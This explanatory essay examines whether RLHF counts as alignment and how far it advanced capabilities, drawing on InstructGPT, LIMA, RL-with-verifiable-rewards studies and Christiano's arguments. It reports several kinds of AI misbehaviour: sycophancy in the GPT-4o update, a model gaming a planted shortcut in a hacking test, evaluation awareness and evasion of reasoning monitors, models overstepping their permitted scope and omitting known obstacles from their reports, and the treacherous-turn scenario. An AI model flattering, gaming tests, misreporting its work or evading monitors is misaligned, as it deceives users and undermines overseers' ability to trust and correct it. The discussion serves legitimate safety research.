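Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples. The prompt achieved part of what the training had, as one would expect if the training partly elicited abilities GPT-3 already had.

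These preferences don't show that the small model was more capable than the large one. More than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and GPT-3 often failed to treat a prompt as a request. When someone asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while the large InstructGPT began the story.

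InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text. But when researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. The additional training probably made the model more likely to do what the prompt asked rather than teaching it a new skill, since GPT-3 had already been trained on plenty of abuse from the internet.

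Training InstructGPT took far less computation than pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations a second. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60, less than 2% as much, and fine-tuning on the demonstrations took 4.9. Such a large change in behaviour from so little computation is easier to explain if the model already had most of the ability, although a short course of training can still teach a model something.

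After reinforcement learning, the models also did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would tempt people to use more capable but unaligned models. They reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This made the declines smaller on every benchmark and raised one score above GPT-3's, but the models still lagged on translation and two reading tests. Raising β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

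Anthropic's researchers found that the alignment tax, the loss of ability caused by alignment training, depended on the size of the model. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not compromise large models' performance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) averaged scores on seven language tests for models of many sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Small models scored worse after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on questions posed without examples, and did about as well as before when the prompt included a few.

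If RLHF had added knowledge, the large models should have kept some of their advantage when both versions were given examples. Instead, the examples helped the models without RLHF about as much as RLHF had helped the others, so most of the negative tax seems to come from drawing out abilities the models already had. These results cover models from 2022 or earlier and don't show how large the tax is for current systems.

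Benchmark scores also don't show what a model is aiming at. In an experiment that bears on this more directly, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained chatbots against one reward model and compared its scores with those from the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Part of the apparent improvement now came from peculiarities of that reward model that the other didn't share. The training had rewarded both helping people and scoring well, just as the levels on which the CoinRun agent learned to run right had rewarded two things at once. While the two coincide, we can't tell from a chatbot's answers which it has learned to pursue, and this is one reason people dispute whether the result should be called alignment.

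### Is alignment training mostly style?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta and several universities tested how little training a chatbot needs. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment training.

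"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning or human ratings. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. A thousand examples can't contain the knowledge needed to answer 300 varied questions, so pretraining must have supplied most of it.

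That result supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis. GPT-4 won outright in the other 57% of comparisons. Asking crowd workers which answer they prefer also doesn't test whether either model can solve a hard problem, an ability that further training might improve. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related objection that such experiments show superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment, but not how much of alignment is superficial.

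*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) explains that the hypothesis is also poorly defined. Supporters variously point out that a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or a good prompt can be enough. These are different facts, and "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague enough for critics to read the hypothesis in ways that make it false. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which also supplies the program length K in Legg and Hutter's formula.

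### Success within many attempts

The clearest evidence comes from a related kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the model receives a reward of 1 or 0. Because this training uses no human ratings, the results bear on RLHF only by analogy, but they address the same question about elicitation with a score that is much harder to dispute.

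*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of single attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should score higher than the original when k is small and lose that advantage as k grows.

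This happened across several families of models, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. In one of their own training runs, the researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on 821 mathematics problems held back from training.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
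| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt success nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once shrank. These runs had no penalty for drift, so the penalty can't have confined the model to its old solutions. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 problems at least once, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23. Lucky guesses don't explain the original model's higher total. When the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions, they found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 that the original model solved.

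The evidence for shrinkage is weaker than the evidence for a lack of growth. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and the resulting models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the held-back problems within 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% for the original model. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the score at every number of attempts. Training can therefore extend the range of problems these models can solve, provided it has a source of new solutions.

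Yue and colleagues conclude that current training methods don't produce fundamentally new reasoning. Whether these methods also leave *capability* unchanged depends on how capability is defined, and the usual definition doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets. One correct answer in 256 is enough for someone with a program that can pick it out. Anyone else can't tell it from the other 255, so for them the model can do the job only after training.

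*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) goes further, counting training as expanding capability only if the trained model solves some problem that the original could not solve "at any sampling budget", meaning with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this is almost impossible to satisfy, because a model that gives every answer some probability will eventually produce the right one. A useful test therefore has to limit the number of attempts, and the limit affects whether training counts as expanding capability.

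### Longer training

The most prominent challenge to Yue and colleagues was ProRL, a method for much longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. It periodically resets the reference model, so the trained model can drift further from the original over many rounds. Its developers argued that the ceiling appears mainly in fields such as mathematics, where the original model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere.

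Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models question by question, with as many as 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved at least once. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts may or may not succeed in a given test, but luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

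The results behind these averages vary widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of questions at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% at first and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other puzzle tasks, the first ProRL version kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits part of what ProRL's developers claimed, but the numbers are small.

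Two smaller experiments from 2026 suggest slightly different answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model formatting, much as the LIMA hypothesis would predict, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under a lenient scoring rule. The paper interprets this gain as a modest improvement in reasoning itself. The gain could also reflect greater reliability, since an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

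The other, *What Broke & Why* (2026), reports practical lessons from training. The original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. Because of this result, the developers cancelled a planned longer run. They describe the result as decisive for their own system but not as a general law, and they had not tried the ProRL recipe. Thirty problems are too few to show that the model lost any ability, though a large gain would probably have been visible.

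### When reinforcement learning does add something

A weakness of all these experiments is that nobody knows exactly what data the original models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

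On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the success rate on the first attempt but never within 128 attempts, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues found. But training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could already solve occasionally, raised success within 128 attempts on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the original model had scored almost zero. The largest gain was 42%. Reinforcement learning on problems that were far too hard did not help in the same way.

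GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer according to how far it beats the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. When a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem and GRPO samples eight answers, all eight are wrong more than 99% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore argues for training the model on progressively harder problems, each of which it can barely solve when it reaches them.

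Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a new setting, such as word problems about a school instead of a zoo. When the share was zero or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not transfer the model's skills to the new setting. When it was 1%, reinforcement learning could transfer them, even to problems of 20 operations, although the pretraining data for that setting contained only the simplest two-operation problems.

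Other experiments also show that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models could then handle more numbers than they had seen in training, and expressions with new structures. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model that learned the component skills before reinforcement learning scored 36.93% on the hardest test of combining them, compared with 10.46% for a model that learned by imitating the combined tasks.

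This evidence reconciles much of the dispute, at least for small models and artificial tasks. Reinforcement learning adds little to what a model can do on problems that pretraining already covered, but it can add a good deal on problems just beyond them. The evidence also counts against the strong form of the LIMA hypothesis, because the solutions of 15 to 20 operations were not practically available before reinforcement learning and were not a matter of format. It is not settled whether large models behave the same way on real problems, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated in October 2026.

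Many developers now prepare a pretrained model for reinforcement learning with "mid-training" on selected data. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, splitting a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing mid-training data for the skills that reinforcement learning will later combine, rather than for the best immediate score. A laboratory that does this can no longer credit the resulting ability to one stage. The same reinforcement learning might add an ability to one model, elicit it from a second, and do nothing for a third that never learned the component skills.

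## Does training a model to follow human intent count as alignment?

The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT seems mostly to have drawn on abilities GPT-3 already had. Some researchers think this makes it a clear case of alignment, because the training corrected what the model did with those abilities. Others think it doesn't address the real problem. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, thinks whether such work counts as alignment depends on which failure it addresses.

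### The case for yes

Training that makes a model try harder to follow instructions makes it better aligned in the intent sense. One can hold this view without claiming that the model is aligned in every respect or would stay aligned if it became much more powerful.

They also argue that basic methods have to exist before anyone can study harder problems. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, describes training on human evaluations of a model's actions as the simplest plausible plan for alignment. In 2015 he already expected simple versions of this plan to run into trouble. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to doubted the plan because human evaluations seemed too expensive to train on. Since they didn't expect the method to work at all, they had little interest in how it might fail in very powerful systems.

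Several proposals for harder problems reuse parts of RLHF. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help them evaluate another system's work. Both involve learning a reward from an expensive overseer. Researchers with a working system can also test predictions about how it will fail, which Christiano thinks is important because the safety community takes weak arguments too seriously. He warns that if the community avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, it might do no engineering and then struggle to implement its own ideas.

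This is a good argument that early RLHF research prepared the way for other alignment research. It applies less to a project that improves RLHF today, because the basic method works and companies have their own reasons to refine it.

### The case for no

People who answer no are usually thinking of a system that can deceive or overpower its overseers. Training on human ratings rewards answers that look good to the raters. With a weak model this is mostly harmless, since its bad answers tend to look bad. A system that understands its raters well can earn high ratings by misleading them, and further training would then make it mislead them more often. Something similar happened in an early experiment with human feedback, when researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp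 it.

A system might also behave well throughout training and then turn against people once they can no longer stop it. Writers on AI risk call this a treacherous turn. The system's overseers would have rated it highly until then, so they would have had no warning from the ratings.

Some critics add that "human preference" in practice means commercial usefulness, because companies collect ratings to improve their products. OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), partly supports them, because usefulness to customers is a large part of what the company trains for, but not all of it. The company treats its tests of mathematics, coding and chat as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", and before a launch it checks which version a small group of users prefers. But it also rewards answers for being correct, being safe and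 following its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave.

Christiano concedes that if learning from human evaluations can't work for powerful systems, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF research aren't real. He doubts that critics have shown it can't work. Almost all their arguments concern systems beyond human level, and it isn't clear how far beyond. He thinks it's an open empirical question whether deceptive systems will emerge despite simple countermeasures, and that the existing arguments might justify a probability of 50% but not 90%. He also expects that people can improve on basic RLHF.

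Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems by removing their visible symptoms. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with weak overseers and have stronger overseers check the results.

These replies make a reasonable case for continuing the research, but they don't show that a highly rated model is aligned in the sense the critics care about. If there were a 50% chance of deception, good ratings would be poor grounds for trusting a system that could do great harm.

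### When RLHF work qualifies

Christiano rejects what he calls "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress.'" In his view, improving or studying RLHF is not automatically alignment, and researchers should justify it with an argument that it helps address important failures. He is particularly excited about four kinds of work:

- making models robust where developers cannot train on examples from actual use, or where even failures too rare to show up in the training data matter
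- getting models to give more correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge the results and training has no other source of feedback on them
- fixing clear alignment failures, in which there is good reason to believe that a model "knows" something it isn't telling people, or "knows" what they want and does something else
- creating small, controlled examples of the most dangerous failures, such as an agent that turns on its overseers because it has learned to exploit its reward

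RLHF can miss rare failures. If developers fine-tune a model on 30,000 prompts, a mistake it makes once in a million uses will probably never come up, so nobody can penalize it. This hardly matters for a chatbot that writes birthday poems, but it might for a system that controls a power station. Christiano suggests studying such failures in artificial settings where researchers keep the training data small.

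Christiano's condition about feedback excludes much of the reinforcement learning that has raised scores in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The same algorithm could qualify when researchers use it on questions that neither a program nor a person can easily check. Christiano therefore sorts projects by the failure they address, and RLHF can count as alignment research or not, depending on how it is used.

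It is hard to agree on which failures are important, because someone mainly worried about social harm would choose different ones from someone worried about takeover. Christiano also offers the list as work he would like to see rather than a complete definition, so a project that isn't on it could still qualify if its researchers had a good enough argument.

### Four test cases

Suppose developers use human ratings to train a model, with one of four results.

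| Result of the training | People who answer yes | People who answer no | Christiano's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more polite | Alignment, if people want politeness | No bearing on the hard problem | Probably doesn't qualify, since rudeness is rarely an important failure |
| It stops stating falsehoods it can recognise as false | Alignment | Some progress, unless it has only learned which falsehoods raters catch | Qualifies |
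| It does better on tasks its overseers cannot judge | Alignment, if it is trying to give the answers people want | Part of the hard problem, which ordinary ratings may worsen | Qualifies if the answers are more correct and not just more convincing |
| It behaves well only when it believes people are testing it | Not aligned, despite better test results | The failure they fear | The training doesn't qualify, but building such a model to study it does |

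Flattery poses a difficulty for the view that training a model to follow human intent counts as alignment. If alignment means bringing a model closer to what users want, and users want flattery, then making the model more flattering is progress in alignment. People who hold this view can avoid that conclusion by defining intent as what users would want on reflection, or as what the developer wants, but then they need some evidence of intent besides human ratings.

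When a model says something false, it matters a lot whether it can recognise the falsehood or is just ignorant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released in September 2026, includes a test that comes closer to separating ignorance from misdirection. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often they failed to mention this in their final message. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A model whose search has just failed presumably has the information it needs to say so, so its silence is a good candidate for Christiano's third kind of failure. The test doesn't show whether Astra also admits to failures that are harder for people to notice.

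Developers can train a model on tasks that overseers cannot judge in two nearly opposite ways. If they only ask people to rate answers they don't understand, the training will reward confidence and fluency. They can instead give the raters better tools, or study whether honesty on checkable questions carries over to questions the raters can't check. Both are forms of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people could not judge unaided. Successful scalable oversight also makes the model more useful on hard tasks, so work that meets Christiano's criterion often advances capabilities too.

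All three positions agree that a model that behaves well only when tested is not aligned. The practical problem is finding out whether a particular model does this. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a shortcut in the infrastructure around them. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra didn't do so in any of its attempts, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the absence of attacks doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. Six days after publishing the report, it added that readers should weigh such results together with its findings on evaluation awareness, which are signs that a model recognises when it is being tested.

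A model may recognise a test but behave well for other reasons. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for written reasoning in which a model considers how people will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Only oversight gaming is evidence that good behaviour is for show, and both measures rely on the model writing its reasoning down.

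To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than a test with a single planted shortcut, although a model that can recognise a test might recognise a simulation too.

### Is alignment just part of capabilities?

Some people think that alignment is just a way of making AI more capable. They point out that developers want capable systems and so, in effect, judge alignment by how reliably a model does its tasks. Methods that researchers proposed for alignment also tend to raise scores on ordinary tasks. When OpenAI researchers tested debate in 2018, for example, it improved the accuracy of image classification. And companies want models that follow instructions, because customers will pay for them. If this is right,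 alignment may not be neglected, since the market will supply it.

If "capabilities" means anything that makes AI more useful or desirable to a person or company, then alignment is a subset of capabilities by definition, and defenders of the distinction can accept that. It would be a very small subset, though. Faster chips, the software that runs on them, better training algorithms and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) have all made AI far more useful, but none of them is a method for choosing what a system tries to do.

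GPT-4 gives users what they want more often than GPT-3 did, and the objectors attribute most of the improvement to computing power. They reply that faster chips would therefore improve alignment too. This follows only if alignment means performing well. GPT-4 may understand requests better than GPT-3 without trying any harder to satisfy them, and that would not make it more aligned in Christiano's sense.

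Whether alignment is a subset of capabilities research also depends on the definition of capabilities. If capabilities include abilities that a model doesn't show by default, alignment isn't a subset, because eliciting such an ability makes the model more useful without adding a capability.

A more important reply is that work can be part of what makes a product safe without the market demanding it in time. A hypothetical AI agent as competent as a brilliant employee, but with no more concern for other people than a sociopath has, could make plans, invent tools and earn a great deal of money. Its owner would profit for as long as they could control it, so buyers would have no immediate reason to insist that the developer work out how to give it any concern for others. Chatbots trained on human writing may not turn out like this agent, so the example isn't a prediction. Customers reward the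 good behaviour they can see, and two decisions by OpenAI give some idea of how far that incentive extends.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

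The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

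Checks before the launch had not stopped it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

People who trust commercial demand can point out that OpenAI, which reported 500 million weekly users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, withdrew a product within days because it behaved badly. They can add that the primary reward signal had worked, so the fault was in the choice of feedback, not in training on feedback. Critics can answer that the market's own signals, ratings and user preference, helped cause the problem and then helped get the launch approved. OpenAI also found the problem only after release, and could correct it because the flattery was easy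 to see and the model could not resist a rollback.

The episode also makes it harder to answer the question with a simple yes. The model gave many users answers they liked but broke a rule against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec. It had become more aligned with users' momentary preferences and less aligned with the developer's stated intent. The phrase "following human intent" doesn't specify which of these a developer should train for.

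### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, it fell short on alignment tests that assess whether a system follows human intent. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

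Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the company has to balance "staying within scope" against "laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task meets resistance. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Customers want an agent that finishes the job without exceeding its permission, but training for persistence can make it less restrained. OpenAI had described the same tension in its report on GPT-6 Astra, where it traced most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading users' instructions too permissively.

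The models before and after it also show that more capable models don't always follow intent better, even at a company with strong commercial reasons to want them to.

| Model | What OpenAI found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | More inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting restrictions and staying within its authorised scope | Released |
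| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deceptive than its predecessor, and worse at staying within scope | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work | Released |

The finding on GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's system card, which reported the model's safety results. At the time, a tendency to exceed the user's intent was evidently not enough to stop a release.

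Those who expect the market to secure alignment can still say that OpenAI gave up a more capable product just before its developer conference because an agent that oversteps and misreports isn't fit to sell. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch even when users react well. The decision also fits that promise, and this time OpenAI found the problem in testing before the public did.

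It is hard to know how much commercial demand drove the decision. Mint also reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and that OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after another incident. Fear of another scandal, or of what an unreliable agent might do, would explain the decision just as well as customers' wishes. People who answer no can add that the tests caught a model that misbehaved while OpenAI was watching. The tests provide much less protection against a model that behaves well until it is released.

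OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading people who monitor its written reasoning. He argues that similar alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The same score is weaker evidence of alignment when the model is more likely to know it is being tested, but that doesn't show that the model behaves worse in ordinary use.

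## How much has safety research advanced capabilities?

RLHF began as a safety project and ended up in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Researchers call it a capability spillover when safety work advances capabilities. Some spillovers are direct, as when a method for checking a model's reasoning lets it solve more mathematics problems. Others are financial, as when safety research makes a product more attractive and the income pays for larger models. To measure how much the research advanced capabilities in either case, we have to show that a company used it and estimate, mostly by guesswork, when the company would have got the same result without it.

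*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated blog post encouraging capabilities researchers to take up alignment, calls RLHF the most prominent example of alignment work that also improved capabilities. It is also the example people have debated in the most detail.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano describes how RLHF reached a product. He wanted it as a first step towards harder techniques, such as debate. An early prototype on language models, in mid-2017, didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first language-model project in 2019, after building a lot of infrastructure for working with such models. Christiano took over the team and polished the result until it seemed ready for production, and some of his colleagues then went on to apply it. Nobody disputes that the product descends from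 the safety project, but people disagree about how much difference this made.

In a footnote he added long after the post, Christiano "wildly" guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. The guess covers his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF. He thinks this work put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

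A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver found the original post hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he saw as roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

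Christiano answered that the models had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. But he thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI was already offering programmers a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions, and it had not become popular in the same way.

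Two models that OpenAI offered to programmers allow a rough comparison. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highest. For text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, it used reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that OpenAI may have changed other things too, including the pretraining data. A bigger problem is that text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison provides some evidence about the effect of the reinforcement learning step but very little about the effect of human feedback as a whole.

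The critic soon found what he considered better evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly with users that he called it "economically unviable". The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it to imitate chat transcripts, without RLHF. If so, the next best method had failed where RLHF succeeded. Benchmark scores might not show this difference, according to another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, because they measure average performance on tame questions, whereas a large company worries about what its chatbot will do when people set out to provoke it. This is a good reason not to conclude from similar scores that RLHF hardly mattered commercially. But the Sydney case depends on Gwern's guess about its training, and users also tried to manipulate Sydney by planting pages for it to find when it searched the web.

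### From dollars to weeks

The two men disagreed less than it first appeared from their figures of $10 billion and "a few days". The critic counted AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He guessed that about half of this varied from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT accounted for half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion was therefore 8% to 20% of the amount he attributed to products.

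Christiano had objected that if every important event in AI had an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the total. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed because, when causes are independent, their variances add up rather than the effects themselves. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². He was also happy to accept $10 billion once he saw that it meant 2% to 5% of the total.

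| Whose guess | What sped AI up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in total AI investment | 1 to 2 weeks, or less than a week if the rise lasts one year |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The critic | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

The critic's last figure is higher mainly because he multiplied the effect of the money ChatGPT attracted by three to five. He thought this money would go more directly into building human-level AI than most AI investment does, though he admitted to huge uncertainty. He had also claimed that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. None of these figures comes from a tested model. Another commenter thought the investment total was far too high and suggested about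 $50 billion for the major companies together. If that is right, either ChatGPT attracted less than $10 billion or its share of the total was much larger than 5%.

### What would have happened anyway

Christiano thinks RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He says that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have wanted to make something useful. The critic was unimpressed by this example because Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and wanted to see an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's circle. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

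The critic also said he had warned for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. People had replied that if this were true, researchers with commercial aims would already be working on RLHF. After ChatGPT, that is a poor argument for expecting safety research to have no commercial effect, because companies can overlook a profitable method for years.

If RLHF was coming anyway, the research only made it arrive sooner. Making ten billion dollars arrive six months early is a much smaller effect than producing ten billion dollars that would never have arrived. One commenter thought this reasoning was self-defeating, because developing RLHF for safety achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that the benefits and harms of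 doing so have to be compared.

Christiano's reply is right, but it also commits him to the claim that an early start helped safety research more than it helped commerce. His reason for thinking so is that his team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, when its main use was to prepare for the next technique. But the next techniques weren't ready. He had expected debate, and methods that break a question into smaller ones, to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He regards this as the most compelling argument against the value of the early work, since researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that work on smaller models.

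### Does delay only store up progress?

Christiano thinks even a successful delay might have achieved little. If nobody had made language models easier to use, people would have kept underestimating them, and investment would have grown more slowly. But the models would still have had the same abilities. Once someone brought them out, investors would have discovered their mistake, and progress would have sped up abruptly. Writers on AI call such stored-up progress an "overhang". By the same reasoning, Christiano would rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers can increase spending faster when they start from a low level.

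This matters to him because he expects most effective safety work to come late, when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous and can study deception in them directly. Suppose that without RLHF, useful chatbots would have arrived twelve months later, but developers would then have caught up to within two months. Dangerous systems would have arrived two months later, but researchers would have had ten fewer months with useful chatbots before then.

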